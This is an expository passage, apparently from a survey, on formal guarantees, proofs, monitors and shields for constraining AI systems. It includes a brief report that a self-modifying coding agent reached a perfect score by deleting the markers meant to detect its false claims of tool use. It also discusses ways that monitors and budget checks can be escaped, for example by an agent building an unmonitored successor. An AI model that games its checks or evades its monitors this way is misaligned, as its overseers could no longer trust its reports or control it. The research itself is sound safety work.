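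Weaver keeps the agent's reasoning but changes the condition for acting. He adds a notion of "assertible", meaning roughly that a statement has a perfect justification, and constructs a theory that proves that all of its own theorems are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the theory never proves a false statement of arithmetic, and never proves that such a statement is assertible. An agent could therefore act whenever it proves that the relevant statement is assertible. However, it can't in general infer A from "A is assertible", and it can't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

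Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares asked what an agent can know about a successor smarter than itself. The central principle, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) on their paper, is that an agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. An agent therefore has to approve a smarter successor's design on more abstract grounds. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Vingean reflection*, compares this to IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers didn't know which moves it would make against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched for moves and had good reason to believe it would try to win. Fallenstein and Soares studied agents that rely on formal proof because this was the best available model of such abstract reasoning, though they doubted that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on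 proofs.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and refines them over time. The probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay one dollar if a statement is true. The prices must not let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

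Such an algorithm learns to trust its own future beliefs. Roughly, if it learns that it will later give a statement a probability of 90%, it gives the statement about 90% now. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the algorithm never has to prove that its later beliefs are true. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently, doesn't make decisions, and has its good properties only in the limit or after a time that may be extremely long. So it can't support a guarantee that, from now on, a system will never do something.

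Research on this continues. *Abram Demski*, a mentor page from the research training programme MATS, describes a model for studying when one such algorithm should trust another. One algorithm represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress in AI.

### Proof or tests as the condition for a change

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Utility measures how well the machine achieves its goals. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that such a machine must miss infinitely many real improvements, because a procedure can list all the improvements that have proofs but not all the true ones. Löb's theorem also makes it difficult for the machine to approve a rewritten version that will itself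 act on proofs, since the original has to show that those later proofs will lead to good decisions.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, drops the requirement to prove that a change helps, because such proofs are impractical for most changes. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on programming tasks. Versions that work go into an archive, from which the system picks the starting points for further changes. On a benchmark of real software problems, the score rose from 20% to 50%.

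Tests are a much weaker basis for trust than proofs. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked for a version of a self-modifying system that would stop falsely claiming to have used its tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect false claims.

Moser and colleagues show that tests can mislead even when no version of a system exploits them. Suppose a system is tested on ten tasks with a time limit. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly, and scores 0. The next solves one task fast and eight slowly, and fails the tenth, so its score rises to 1 although it solves only nine. If each update makes the same kind of change, the fifth produces a version that solves five tasks fast and fails the other five. The score has risen with every update, from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the system can solve has fallen from ten to five. An occasional test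 with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.

Proof is more practical when it has to establish something weaker than an increase in utility. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, whose rules can change while it runs. Each change needs a machine-checked Lean proof that it only extends the language, meaning that expressions that already had a result keep it. One accepted change makes a number at the start of an expression multiply the numbers after it, so (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The system rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no such proof exists.

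A person or a language model can propose the changes, since only the checker has to be trusted. The rules for accepting changes can also change if the new rules pass a similar check one level up. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent any of this, because the people who build the system decide to trust Lean, and the interpreter never has to prove that Lean is sound.

### Whether a guarantee survives the next change

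Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can determine in advance whether a safe system will still be safe after it modifies itself. The paper represents self-modification as a function Φ that turns any program *x* into its next version, Φ(*x*). If *P* is the set of acceptable input-output behaviours and φ_*x* is the behaviour of *x*, the programs whose status doesn't change are

{*x* : φ_*x* ∈ *P* ⇔ φ_Φ(*x*) ∈ *P*}

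The main theorem is that, under certain conditions, this set is undecidable. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping one's status.

One condition is that a program counts as unsafe if it never returns anything. This excludes every rule of the form "never do X", because such a program complies with all of them. The problem is easy to fix, since Rice's theorem only needs one behaviour that counts as safe and one that counts as unsafe.

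Applying Rice's theorem directly also requires that programs with the same behaviour always turn into programs with the same behaviour. Real systems edit their code, so two versions that behave identically today could have very different successors. When this condition fails, predicting the effects of a change may still be undecidable for other reasons.

The theorem also assumes that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, so it does not apply to a method of self-modification that always preserves safety.

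Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem doesn't support Gumbau Mezquita's main conclusion that no algorithm can tell whether a program already known to be safe will stay safe. The theorem is about all programs, including those whose present safety is unknown. In the paper's example, a program is safe if it returns an output for every input, and Φ produces a version that returns nothing for any input except 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so for these programs an algorithm that always answers "it will not stay safe" is right every time.

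A system whose behaviour keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate, though the paper concludes otherwise. Suppose the shopping agent can rewrite everything except the few lines that check the budget and make the purchase. It could replace its language model every hour and behave differently each time, and the original budget proof would still hold.

Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the theorem no longer applies if the system may make only certain kinds of changes, but says that this reduces its capacity for self-improvement. Here the reduction is small, since the agent gives up only the ability to edit the check. Ensuring that the check covers all spending is harder. If the agent can build a successor on another computer and give it a second bank account, the budget proof does not cover what that successor buys.

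### Supervisors for supervisors

If no simple check is enough, one AI could supervise another, and a third could supervise the supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this never produces a guarantee. According to the paper, a supervisor weaker than the system it supervises can monitor only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can break a rule in the part that isn't monitored. A supervisor strong enough to monitor everything must itself be a general, self-modifying AI, so its own reliability is uncertain after every change. Adding more supervisors still leaves the top one uncertified.

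The first half of this argument assumes that a supervisor only observes the system's responses to a limited set of inputs. But even a small proof checker can confirm a claim about every input to a much larger program. The budget check also doesn't need to understand the model that proposes purchases.

A supervisor can be able to run any program without modifying itself, though the second half assumes otherwise. An ordinary computer with fixed software can do this, and people can verify that software once and then leave it unchanged. If the top supervisor is fixed code with a proof, the chain of supervisors ends with it.

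The argument is more convincing for rules that no simple program can check, such as "never give harmful advice". Deciding whether advice is harmful takes broad knowledge and good judgement, so in practice a person or another trained model will do it. Developers could stop that model from changing, but they would still have no proof that its judgements are right.

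## Guarantees about effects in the physical world

Many of the events that people most want to rule out happen outside any computer, such as a car hitting a pedestrian or a laboratory machine making a dangerous virus. A proof is about mathematical objects, so it can't refer to these events directly. To prove that an AI will never injure anyone, we would need a mathematical description of its surroundings that determines the consequences of each output, and a formula that specifies which consequences count as injury. The proof would hold for the real world only if the description were accurate enough.

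### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, built a research programme around this idea. They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that three components produce together:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
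- The verifier establishes that the AI meets the specification in the world model. It may do so with a proof, a bound on the probability of failure, or something comparable.

The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should allow too many outcomes rather than too few, since a proof that covers some impossible outcomes still covers the real ones. The specification should reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.

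Without a world model, a verifier can only settle claims about inputs and outputs, for instance that a chatbot never writes a certain sentence. Whether medical advice hurts anyone also depends on the patient's other medicines, which don't appear in the output. But if the verifier can show that an output is acceptable in a world model, nobody has to understand the network that produced it.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety each option would provide if it worked. The table shows some of them.

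| Component | Low | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Safety specification (0–7) | 2: rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets | 4: a logical formula in which neural networks supply the meaning of some concepts | 7: everything that people might want, in all contexts |
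| Verifier (0–10) | 1: improvised tests | 8: a search of the possible inputs with a known limit on what it has missed | 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to read |

For strong guarantees, they want a verifier at level 8 or above. One system can combine models of different levels, such as a precise model of its sensors and a cruder one of the people around it.

One proposal for modelling people is to list everything a person might do and require the verifier to cover all of it, without estimating how likely each action is. The proof about the shopping agent treated prices this way. But if the model lets pedestrians do anything, one could jump in front of a moving car, so only a parked car can be proved safe. To get a useful result, the modeller has to exclude some behaviour, for example by assuming that pedestrians never run faster than 10 metres per second, and the guarantee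 then depends on that assumption.

### Finding proofs and checking them

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that mathematical proof is the way to control AI systems more intelligent than people. They want a powerful AI to search for the proofs and a simple program to check them, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and people can understand the simple program. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include both men, say a proof checker of a few hundred lines of code would be sufficient.

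This part of the argument has held up well. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries passed an independent checker in 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge and Claude also passed, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in November.

Extending the idea to machines requires verifying hardware as well as software. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. In one method, Rowhammer, a program accesses a row of memory cells so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip, although no instruction changed them. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to start with simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on the laws of physics that it meets its specification and reveals tampering. Engineers would combine these into larger systems whose proofs rely on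 the proofs of their parts.

A proof checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from its premises, so a proof that relies on a false premise about a sensor still passes. An AI that is good at finding proofs doesn't remove this problem, and if the same AI also writes the world model, people have to check that model themselves.

### A robot with an unreliable camera

Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a wall in steps of at most 1 metre. Before each step, a neural network estimates the distance to the wall from a camera image. The robot takes the step if the estimate is at least 4 metres, and otherwise stays where it is. We want to prove that it never comes closer than 1 metre to the wall.

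Proving that the network is right about every image is hopeless, because nobody can specify what a wall looks like in every possible image. Sayan Mitra of the University of Illinois and his colleagues get round this with a perception contract, which states how far the network's estimate may be from the truth. The proof about the vehicle assumes that the contract holds. If *d* is the true distance in metres and *e* is the estimate, the contract could be

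|*e* − *d*| ≤ 2

The rest is an ordinary invariant proof. Suppose the robot starts at least 1 metre from the wall, and *d* is at least 1 before some step. If the robot stays where it is, *d* doesn't change. If it moves, *e* must have been at least 4, so *d* was at least 2 and is still at least 1 afterwards.

The proof depends on the camera, the network and the weather only in the inference from "the estimated distance *e* is at least 4" to "the actual distance *d* is at least 2". Suppose fog makes the wall look faint, and the network overestimates its distance by 5 metres. When the robot is 1 metre away, the estimate is 6, so the robot drives into the wall. The proof contains no mistake, but it doesn't apply in this fog. It also wouldn't apply if the robot slid more than 1 metre on ice, or if the obstacle were a lorry reversing towards it.

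The engineers could choose a wider band. If the estimate may be wrong by up to *E* metres, the robot is safe as long as it moves only when the estimate is at least *E* + 2. But it may then stop almost 2*E* + 2 metres from the wall. That is almost 6 metres when *E* is 2 and almost 12 metres when *E* is 5, which is too far away to be much use for deliveries.

Since nobody can prove that the network keeps to the contract, engineers have to test it against images for which they know the true distance. The tests have the limits of any sampling, so a clean record on sunny days is no evidence about fog. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for what is left of a guarantee when its world model may be wrong. If the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe in the model is safe for *n* steps in reality with probability at least

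(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the camera breaks its contract at most once in a million readings and takes ten readings per second, the guaranteed probability is about 96% after an hour and 42% after a day. The formula is also valid only if ε holds at every step, whatever came before, but bad readings tend to cluster. After fog spoils one reading, the chance that the next is also bad is far higher than one in a million.

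Contracts are still useful because they show engineers which conditions to worry about. Mitra's group applied the method to an aircraft that uses a camera to land. The analysis identified conditions under which the aircraft can land safely and others, such as a low sun, that might make the landing unsafe.

An autonomous vehicle can also check its assumptions while it drives. In one example from Dalrymple and colleagues, monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions takes over. The delivery robot's backup system could simply stop the robot.

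The robot has difficulty knowing when to stop, because it can't measure its own error without knowing the true distance. It can compare the camera with a second sensor. If each sensor fails once in a thousand readings and the failures are independent, both fail on the same reading only once in a million. But fog can blind a camera and a laser rangefinder at the same time, so their failures aren't always independent.

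### Whether anyone can model biology and society

The robot example required a model of only one distance and one wall. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that the threats people worry about most are far too complex for this approach, and that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world won't come in the near term.

His main example is a DNA synthesis machine with a proof that it can't make anything harmful. He argues that to know whether an arbitrary new virus is harmful, we would have to simulate its effects on a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a two-billion-atom cell with a minimal set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. Proving that a chatbot never misinforms anyone would be harder still, because the model's developers can't know who will read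 an answer or where someone will repost it.

A simulation also needs accurate measurements to start from. Dickson cites a project in which scientists at Google mapped a piece of human brain. It took years, covered about a millionth of the brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data that people still had to correct by hand. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this point, writing that a molecule's toxicity depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone.

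Dickson also objects that nobody has ever had such a proof for a deployed physical system, although one would be worth a great deal of money. Engineers formally verified landing software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. This ruled out certain faults in the program but did not guarantee a safe landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about a fifth of the risk to software.

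He adds that even a correct proof about a machine's design wouldn't show that the machine a buyer receives matches the design. The buyer would have to inspect the machine down to its circuits, and a customer of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all.

These objections are convincing against a proof that a machine never causes harm of any kind, but Dalrymple and colleagues also propose narrower claims. Their example is a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, and the proof would have to show that the machine compares every order with the list before it makes anything. That requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. However, the list will omit pathogens that nobody has thought of, and a customer might order harmless-looking fragments and join them later.

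Omohundro replied in the discussion of Dickson's essay that engineers should design systems whose safety they can verify. A proof about a synthesiser would then start with its design rules, for example that the pumps have no power until a separate circuit approves the order. He expects the transition to provably safe technology to be very hard, possibly with great loss of life, but he thinks that more powerful adversaries will make it necessary and that AI that is better at mathematics will make it possible.

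He has a point about precedent. Proofs used to take so much work that the lack of one was weak evidence that it was impossible, and in 2026 AI made proofs about software much easier to produce. But making proofs easier doesn't provide a model of the immune system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the objection that the world is too complex. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee by the right amount. This is sensible, but the resulting guarantee may be accurate but of little help, for example that the chance of disaster is at most 30%.

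They also point out that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. An engineer who writes down "the estimate is never wrong by more than 2 metres" knows what to test, and a colleague who knows how fog affects the estimate can object. This is a good reason to write world models, but stating an assumption doesn't make it more likely to be true.

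Proponents' most ambitious argument that sufficiently accurate world models are possible is that an AI can seriously endanger humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require such models. This doesn't follow, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it when something unexpected happens, while a safety proof has to cover every outcome in advance. Besides, the dangerous AI's model might exist only in its weights, where no human expert could audit it.

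Bounds on probability are a more realistic aim than proofs that harm is impossible. According to figures that Dalrymple and colleagues cite, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. Later bridges, designed with better theory, failed at a rate below 0.4% per decade, although nobody had proved that they could never fall. Dickson objects to calling such estimates guarantees, but not to the estimates themselves.

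### The most cautious theory that remains plausible

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a way to bound the probability that an AI's action causes harm when nobody knows which world model is right. It starts with a list of theories about the world, each with a prior probability. As data come in, Bayes' rule raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. For any action the AI proposes, each theory gives a probability of harm. The method takes the highest of these among the theories that are still plausible, and a guardrail blocks the action if it exceeds a limit.

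Suppose that, given the data, theory A has a probability of 90%, B 9% and C 1%. The proposed action has a 0.001% chance of causing harm under A, 1% under B and 50% under C. The average, weighted by the probabilities of the theories, is about 0.6%. The bound is 1% if a theory needs a probability of at least 5% to count as plausible, and 50% if it needs only 0.5%.

So a lot depends on the threshold, and probability theory shows how to choose it. Suppose the true theory is on the list and had a prior probability of *w*. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, its probability never falls below δ*w*, however much data arrives. For it to fall that far, the theories on the list, averaged according to their priors, would have to predict the data at least 1/δ times better than the true theory does. When the true theory generates the data, this ever happens with probability at most δ. So with probability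 at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max P(harm | τ)

where the maximum is over all theories τ whose current probability is at least δ*w*. If the true theory had a prior of at least 10% and we accept a 5% chance of being wrong, the threshold is 0.5%. In the example, the bound is then 50%, and any reasonable guardrail would block the action.

This guarantee about the world holds even if nobody knows which theory is true, provided that the true theory is on the list and its prior is not too small. That is easy to arrange with three theories, but a list rich enough to contain the truth about medicine or politics would be enormous, and each theory's prior would be tiny.

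A common prior gives a theory a probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, where *k* is the number of bits needed to describe the theory. If the true theory takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Suppose a variant differs from the true theory only in predicting that one untried action will cause a disaster. If describing this exception takes 50 more bits, the variant starts out 2⁵⁰ times less probable than the true theory, and the data can't change that ratio because both theories predict them equally well. Once the true theory has a probability near 1, the variant's is near 2⁻⁵⁰, which is still far above the threshold. The guardrail therefore has to block the action, as it would almost any action without a precedent. A higher threshold would let the AI do more, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

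Bengio and colleagues also have a version without a threshold, for data that are independent samples from one fixed source. It multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of harm under that theory, then picks the theory with the highest product. Once the true theory is the most probable, the probability of harm under the chosen theory must be at least as high as under the true one. But nobody can tell for certain when this has happened. The world also isn't a fixed source, especially when powerful AI systems are changing it.

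Both versions assume that someone has defined harm and that a computer can calculate the probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that exact calculation is usually infeasible, and they suggest training neural networks to approximate the probabilities, with errors that shrink as training continues. Until the errors are small, a network may give a dangerous theory too little weight, which would make the bound too low.

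*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a guardrail like this among its research topics. An AI that doesn't pursue goals of its own would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action violates any plausible interpretation of the safety specification, and would reject the action if that probability were too high.

### What funders and researchers expected in 2026

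The largest attempt to put guaranteed safe AI into practice has been the Safeguarded AI programme of the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The £59 million programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the paper that defined the approach. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build a consensus for deploying powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

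In late 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million in funding shortly before applications closed. The money was for an organisation that would develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have most of the needed abilities anyway.

Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, she writes that the £18 million now goes to open-source tools that let large numbers of AI agents write models, specifications and proofs. She also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, so the programme aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme will end in late 2027.

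The tools are meant partly to address the problem of false premises. As AI takes over the search for proofs, Ammann writes, the trusted base shrinks to the specifications and the assumptions around them, so people need better ways to examine those. She wants software that shows people hidden assumptions and awkward cases, and monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model. One open problem she lists, much like Dickson's, is how someone who receives a proof can know that it is about the system in front of them.

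ARIA still plans physical applications such as electricity grids, but it puts cybersecurity first. In December 2026, its *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. The teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. A year earlier, Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

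Cybersecurity offers the closest thing to a counterexample to Dickson's claim that there is no precedent. In HACMS, an American military research programme, verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. But the proofs covered whether attackers could subvert the software, not whether the helicopter would stay in the air. A firewall is a similar case, because its proof only has to cover digital messages, which are far easier to model than weather or people.

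Other researchers have also focused on digital systems. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a report on whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on. A secure data centre would make a model harder to steal or tamper with, but the model could still give dangerous advice.

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore Consensus, including staff of leading AI companies and government safety institutes. In it, Casper and Mindermann write that current methods can't provide strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave and aren't practical for them. They hope further research will lead to bounds on failure like those engineers calculate for jet engines and nuclear reactors. They suggest using formal verification to prove properties of AI-written code, the software around a model, and the measures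 that contain the model.

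## Limits enforced from outside the AI

A monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and can block its actions or stop it. A simple monitor, only a few lines long, can keep a shopping agent within its budget even if nobody understands the model that proposes the purchases. Monitors have an advantage over checkers that must approve or reject a program before it runs. No checker can decide, for every computation C, whether "run C, then open the safe" will open the safe. A monitor doesn't have to predict this, because it can let C run and block the step that opens the safe if the program reaches it.

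### A monitor with two states

Suppose an assistant can read a secret file and send messages to the outside world, but must never send one after reading the file. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) uses nearly the same rule to introduce security automata, which are state machines that process a program's actions one at a time and reject any action for which they have no transition. The automaton for the assistant's rule needs two states, "clean" and "exposed", and starts in "clean".

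- In "clean", reading the secret file leads to "exposed". Every other action leaves the state unchanged.
- In "exposed", sending a message outside has no transition, so the monitor stops the assistant before it sends anything. Every other action leaves the state unchanged.

The table shows the automaton on two traces that contain the same three actions in a different order.

| Step | First trace | State afterwards | Second trace | State afterwards |
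|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send a question outside | clean | Read the secret file | exposed |
| 2 | Read the secret file | exposed | Save a summary on the local disk | exposed |
| 3 | Save a summary on the local disk | exposed | Send a question outside | no transition, so the assistant stops |

The monitor needs only one bit of memory, however long the assistant runs. But the rule is stricter than secrecy requires, because the question in the second trace may have nothing to do with the file. Whether a message reveals the secret depends on what the assistant would have sent if the file had been different, but a monitor observes only the run that happened. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks always enforce some stricter rule.

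The monitor also works only if its definition of "send" includes every way to send a message. Schneider writes that there may be many, some of them buried deep in the system. The assistant must also be unable to alter the monitor.

### What stopping a program can enforce

Schneider proved that a monitor that can only stop a program can enforce only safety properties, requirements that something never happens. The monitor can use only the actions so far and the one about to happen. Because it can't use other possible runs, the requirement has to apply separately to each trace, the sequence of actions in one run. Because it can't use future actions, it has to stop the program as soon as the trace so far is unacceptable, even if a later action would have put things right, since that action might never come. It also has to reject any unacceptable trace after finitely many steps. A requirement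 that meets these conditions is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a customer pays a seller for goods. A monitor can then block every action by the seller except delivery. But it can't make the seller deliver, and if the seller's program is stopped, the customer doesn't get the goods.

Some monitors report a verdict after every action instead of only allowing or blocking it. The verdict is "false" if every possible continuation breaks the requirement, "true" if every possible continuation meets it, and "not yet known" otherwise. For the rule about the secret file, the verdict is "not yet known" until the assistant breaks the rule. It cannot become "true" while the assistant can still read the file and send a message. For "the assistant eventually asks for approval", the verdict becomes "true" when the assistant asks, and cannot become "false" while the assistant might still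 ask. If new requests can always arrive, the verdict on "every request eventually gets an answer" stays "not yet known" forever.

A monitor can guarantee that it will block the assistant's next violation, provided that it can block that kind of event, but even a year of monitoring without incident doesn't prove that the assistant follows the rule.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by stopping the program. Schneider gives the example of a requirement that nobody wait more than a certain number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property, since a finite record can show that the wait was too long, but time keeps passing after the program stops. If the limit is a number of program steps instead, stopping the program works.

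*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) divides events into those a monitor can prevent and those it can only observe. Suppose a rule forbids logins for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce this rule by refusing logins until the time has passed, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock. Now suppose a rule requires every request to lead to a delivery within three time units. The event that breaks this rule is a tick of the clock, which the monitor can't prevent, so it can only record the violation. An algorithm can determine whether a monitor can enforce a given rule if a finite automaton can express the rule, though the algorithm may take a very long time. For rules written as context-free grammars, a more expressive notation, the question is undecidable.

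### Holding actions back

A monitor can enforce more requirements if it can edit a program's actions instead of only stopping the program. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies monitors that can suppress or insert actions. The actions a monitor outputs must obey the requirement, and if the program's own actions already obey it, the monitor must leave them unchanged.

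Suppose a rule requires any agent that acts to eventually write an entry in an audit log. This rule isn't a safety property, because an agent that hasn't written the entry can still write it later. An editing monitor can enforce the rule by holding back the agent's actions while letting the agent continue as if they had gone through. The monitor releases the actions together once the agent writes the entry. If the agent never writes it, none of the actions take effect. Databases handle transactions in much the same way.

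The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An infinite trace σ satisfies a renewal property *P* exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do:

σ ∈ *P* ⇔ {σ′ : σ′ is a finite beginning of σ and σ′ ∈ *P*} is infinite

The monitor releases the actions it is holding whenever the trace so far satisfies *P*, so for a good trace it never stops releasing them. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, which require that something eventually happens. "Every file that the agent opens is eventually closed" is not a renewal property. An agent could open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, and so on. It eventually closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor would never release anything.

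The method also fails for most of what people want AI agents to do. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send the email, because no reply will come unless it is actually sent. The same problem arises when an agent has to search the web before it can continue. Holding actions back works for changes to files or a database, where the monitor can give the agent a private copy to work on.

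### What a monitor can compute

*Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) compares monitors with two other methods. One is to analyse a program before it runs, then accept or reject it. If the analysis must be right about every program, this method can enforce only decidable requirements.

Monitors can go further, but only for requirements whose violations can be confirmed once they happen, as a program's halting can. Of Pérez-Acle's three rules, only the one about the safe qualifies. No monitor of this kind can enforce his rule about answering every request or his rule about keeping a secret from observers without a clock.

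Even a violation that a monitor can confirm may be detected too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished with the resource, the service lends it to another. A program may make this announcement only if it will never use the resource again. To block false announcements, a monitor would have to predict whether the program will use the resource again, which is as hard as the halting problem. The monitor can detect the violation only when the program does so, and by then a second program may be using the resource too.

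The other method is to rewrite a program before it runs, which can enforce some requirements that no monitor can. For example, an untrusted program might be required to behave exactly as it would if a certain secret file didn't exist. Hamlen and colleagues show that deciding whether a program meets this requirement is too hard for a monitor. But a rewriter can change the program so that every directory listing it requests leaves the file out. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and changes nothing if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the rewriter doesn't have to determine which is the case. The equivalent for an AI agent is to give it no access to the secret, which is a stronger protection than inspecting its messages.

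### Stopping before harm is unavoidable

In the physical world, a monitor that waits until the last step to intervene is usually too late. The delivery robot with the unreliable camera could stop instantly at any moment. Suppose a heavier robot has a speed of *v* metres per step. At each step it can raise *v* by 1, lower it by 1 or keep it the same, and it then travels the new number of metres. It must never reach the wall.

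If the robot is 6 metres from the wall at speed 4, the collision is already certain. Even if it brakes as hard as possible, it travels 3 metres, then 2, then 1, and hits the wall. A monitor that blocks only a step into the wall would allow the first two steps, leaving the robot 1 metre away at speed 2. Every step it could then take would end in the wall, and stopping the program wouldn't stop the robot.

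From 7 metres, the robot can still stop with a metre to spare. In general, a robot at speed *v* and distance *d* can avoid the wall exactly when

*d* > *v*(*v* − 1)/2

and a monitor has to keep this condition true at every step. The condition is an invariant, and it has to be stronger than "the robot hasn't hit the wall" for the same reason that the budget with two numbers needed a stronger condition than "*spent* is at most 10".

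A computer can find such conditions by working backwards. It first marks every state in which the harm has happened. It then marks every state from which the environment can bring about a marked state whatever the controller does, and repeats this step until there is nothing new to mark. For the robot, the first round of this step marks 1 metre at speed 2, the second marks 3 metres at speed 3, and the third marks 6 metres at speed 4. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls the states added in this way dangerous. The unmarked states are called the winning region, a term from game theory, because the controller can stay among them for ever whatever the environment does. The calculation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

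A shield is a monitor that keeps a learning system inside the winning region. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, rewarding it for good results, so the system must try actions before it has learned which are harmful. A shield either gives it a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces any unsafe action it picks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) notes that the shield doesn't depend on the details of the learning algorithm, so it can constrain a neural network that nobody has verified.

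Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated drone that delivered packages while a second drone flew around the same area. They built the shield assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. The shielded drone never collided with anything, even in training, and learned its task much faster. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions and did about as well, but only after many crashes.

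Assuming the worst can leave no safe action, so some shields allow a small risk. In a second experiment, wind had a 5% chance of pushing the drone off course. A shield that allowed no risk over the next 20 steps made the drone fly the long way round a building. Shields that allowed a risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, and it earned a higher reward.

A shield can keep each decision within a limit of this kind while the run as a whole exceeds it. In an example from Könighofer and colleagues, the chance of disaster within four steps must be at most 10%. At each step, the system chooses between a harmless action and one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the system could choose the harmless one from then on. If the system survives, the shield permits the risky action at each later step for the same reason. A system that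 takes the risky action all four times has a probability of disaster of 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

All of these guarantees depend on the world model being accurate. If the heavy robot's brakes may fail for one step on ice, then at speed 4 it could travel 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres before it stops, so it would need to be at least 11 metres from the wall. A shield whose model doesn't include ice will still let it drive at speed 4 when it is 7 metres away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* calls the need for a model the method's main downside, but argues that it is unavoidable if the state of the environment determines which actions are safe.

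The models also have to be small enough to search. Könighofer and colleagues report that shields can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may need far more. Most shields require the exact current state, and the calculation becomes much harder, or even undecidable, when the system can observe only part of that state. A drone flying among buildings comes close enough to meeting these conditions, but an agent with internet access does not, because nobody can list the internet's states and work backwards from the bad ones.

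### A proof that holds whatever the AI outputs

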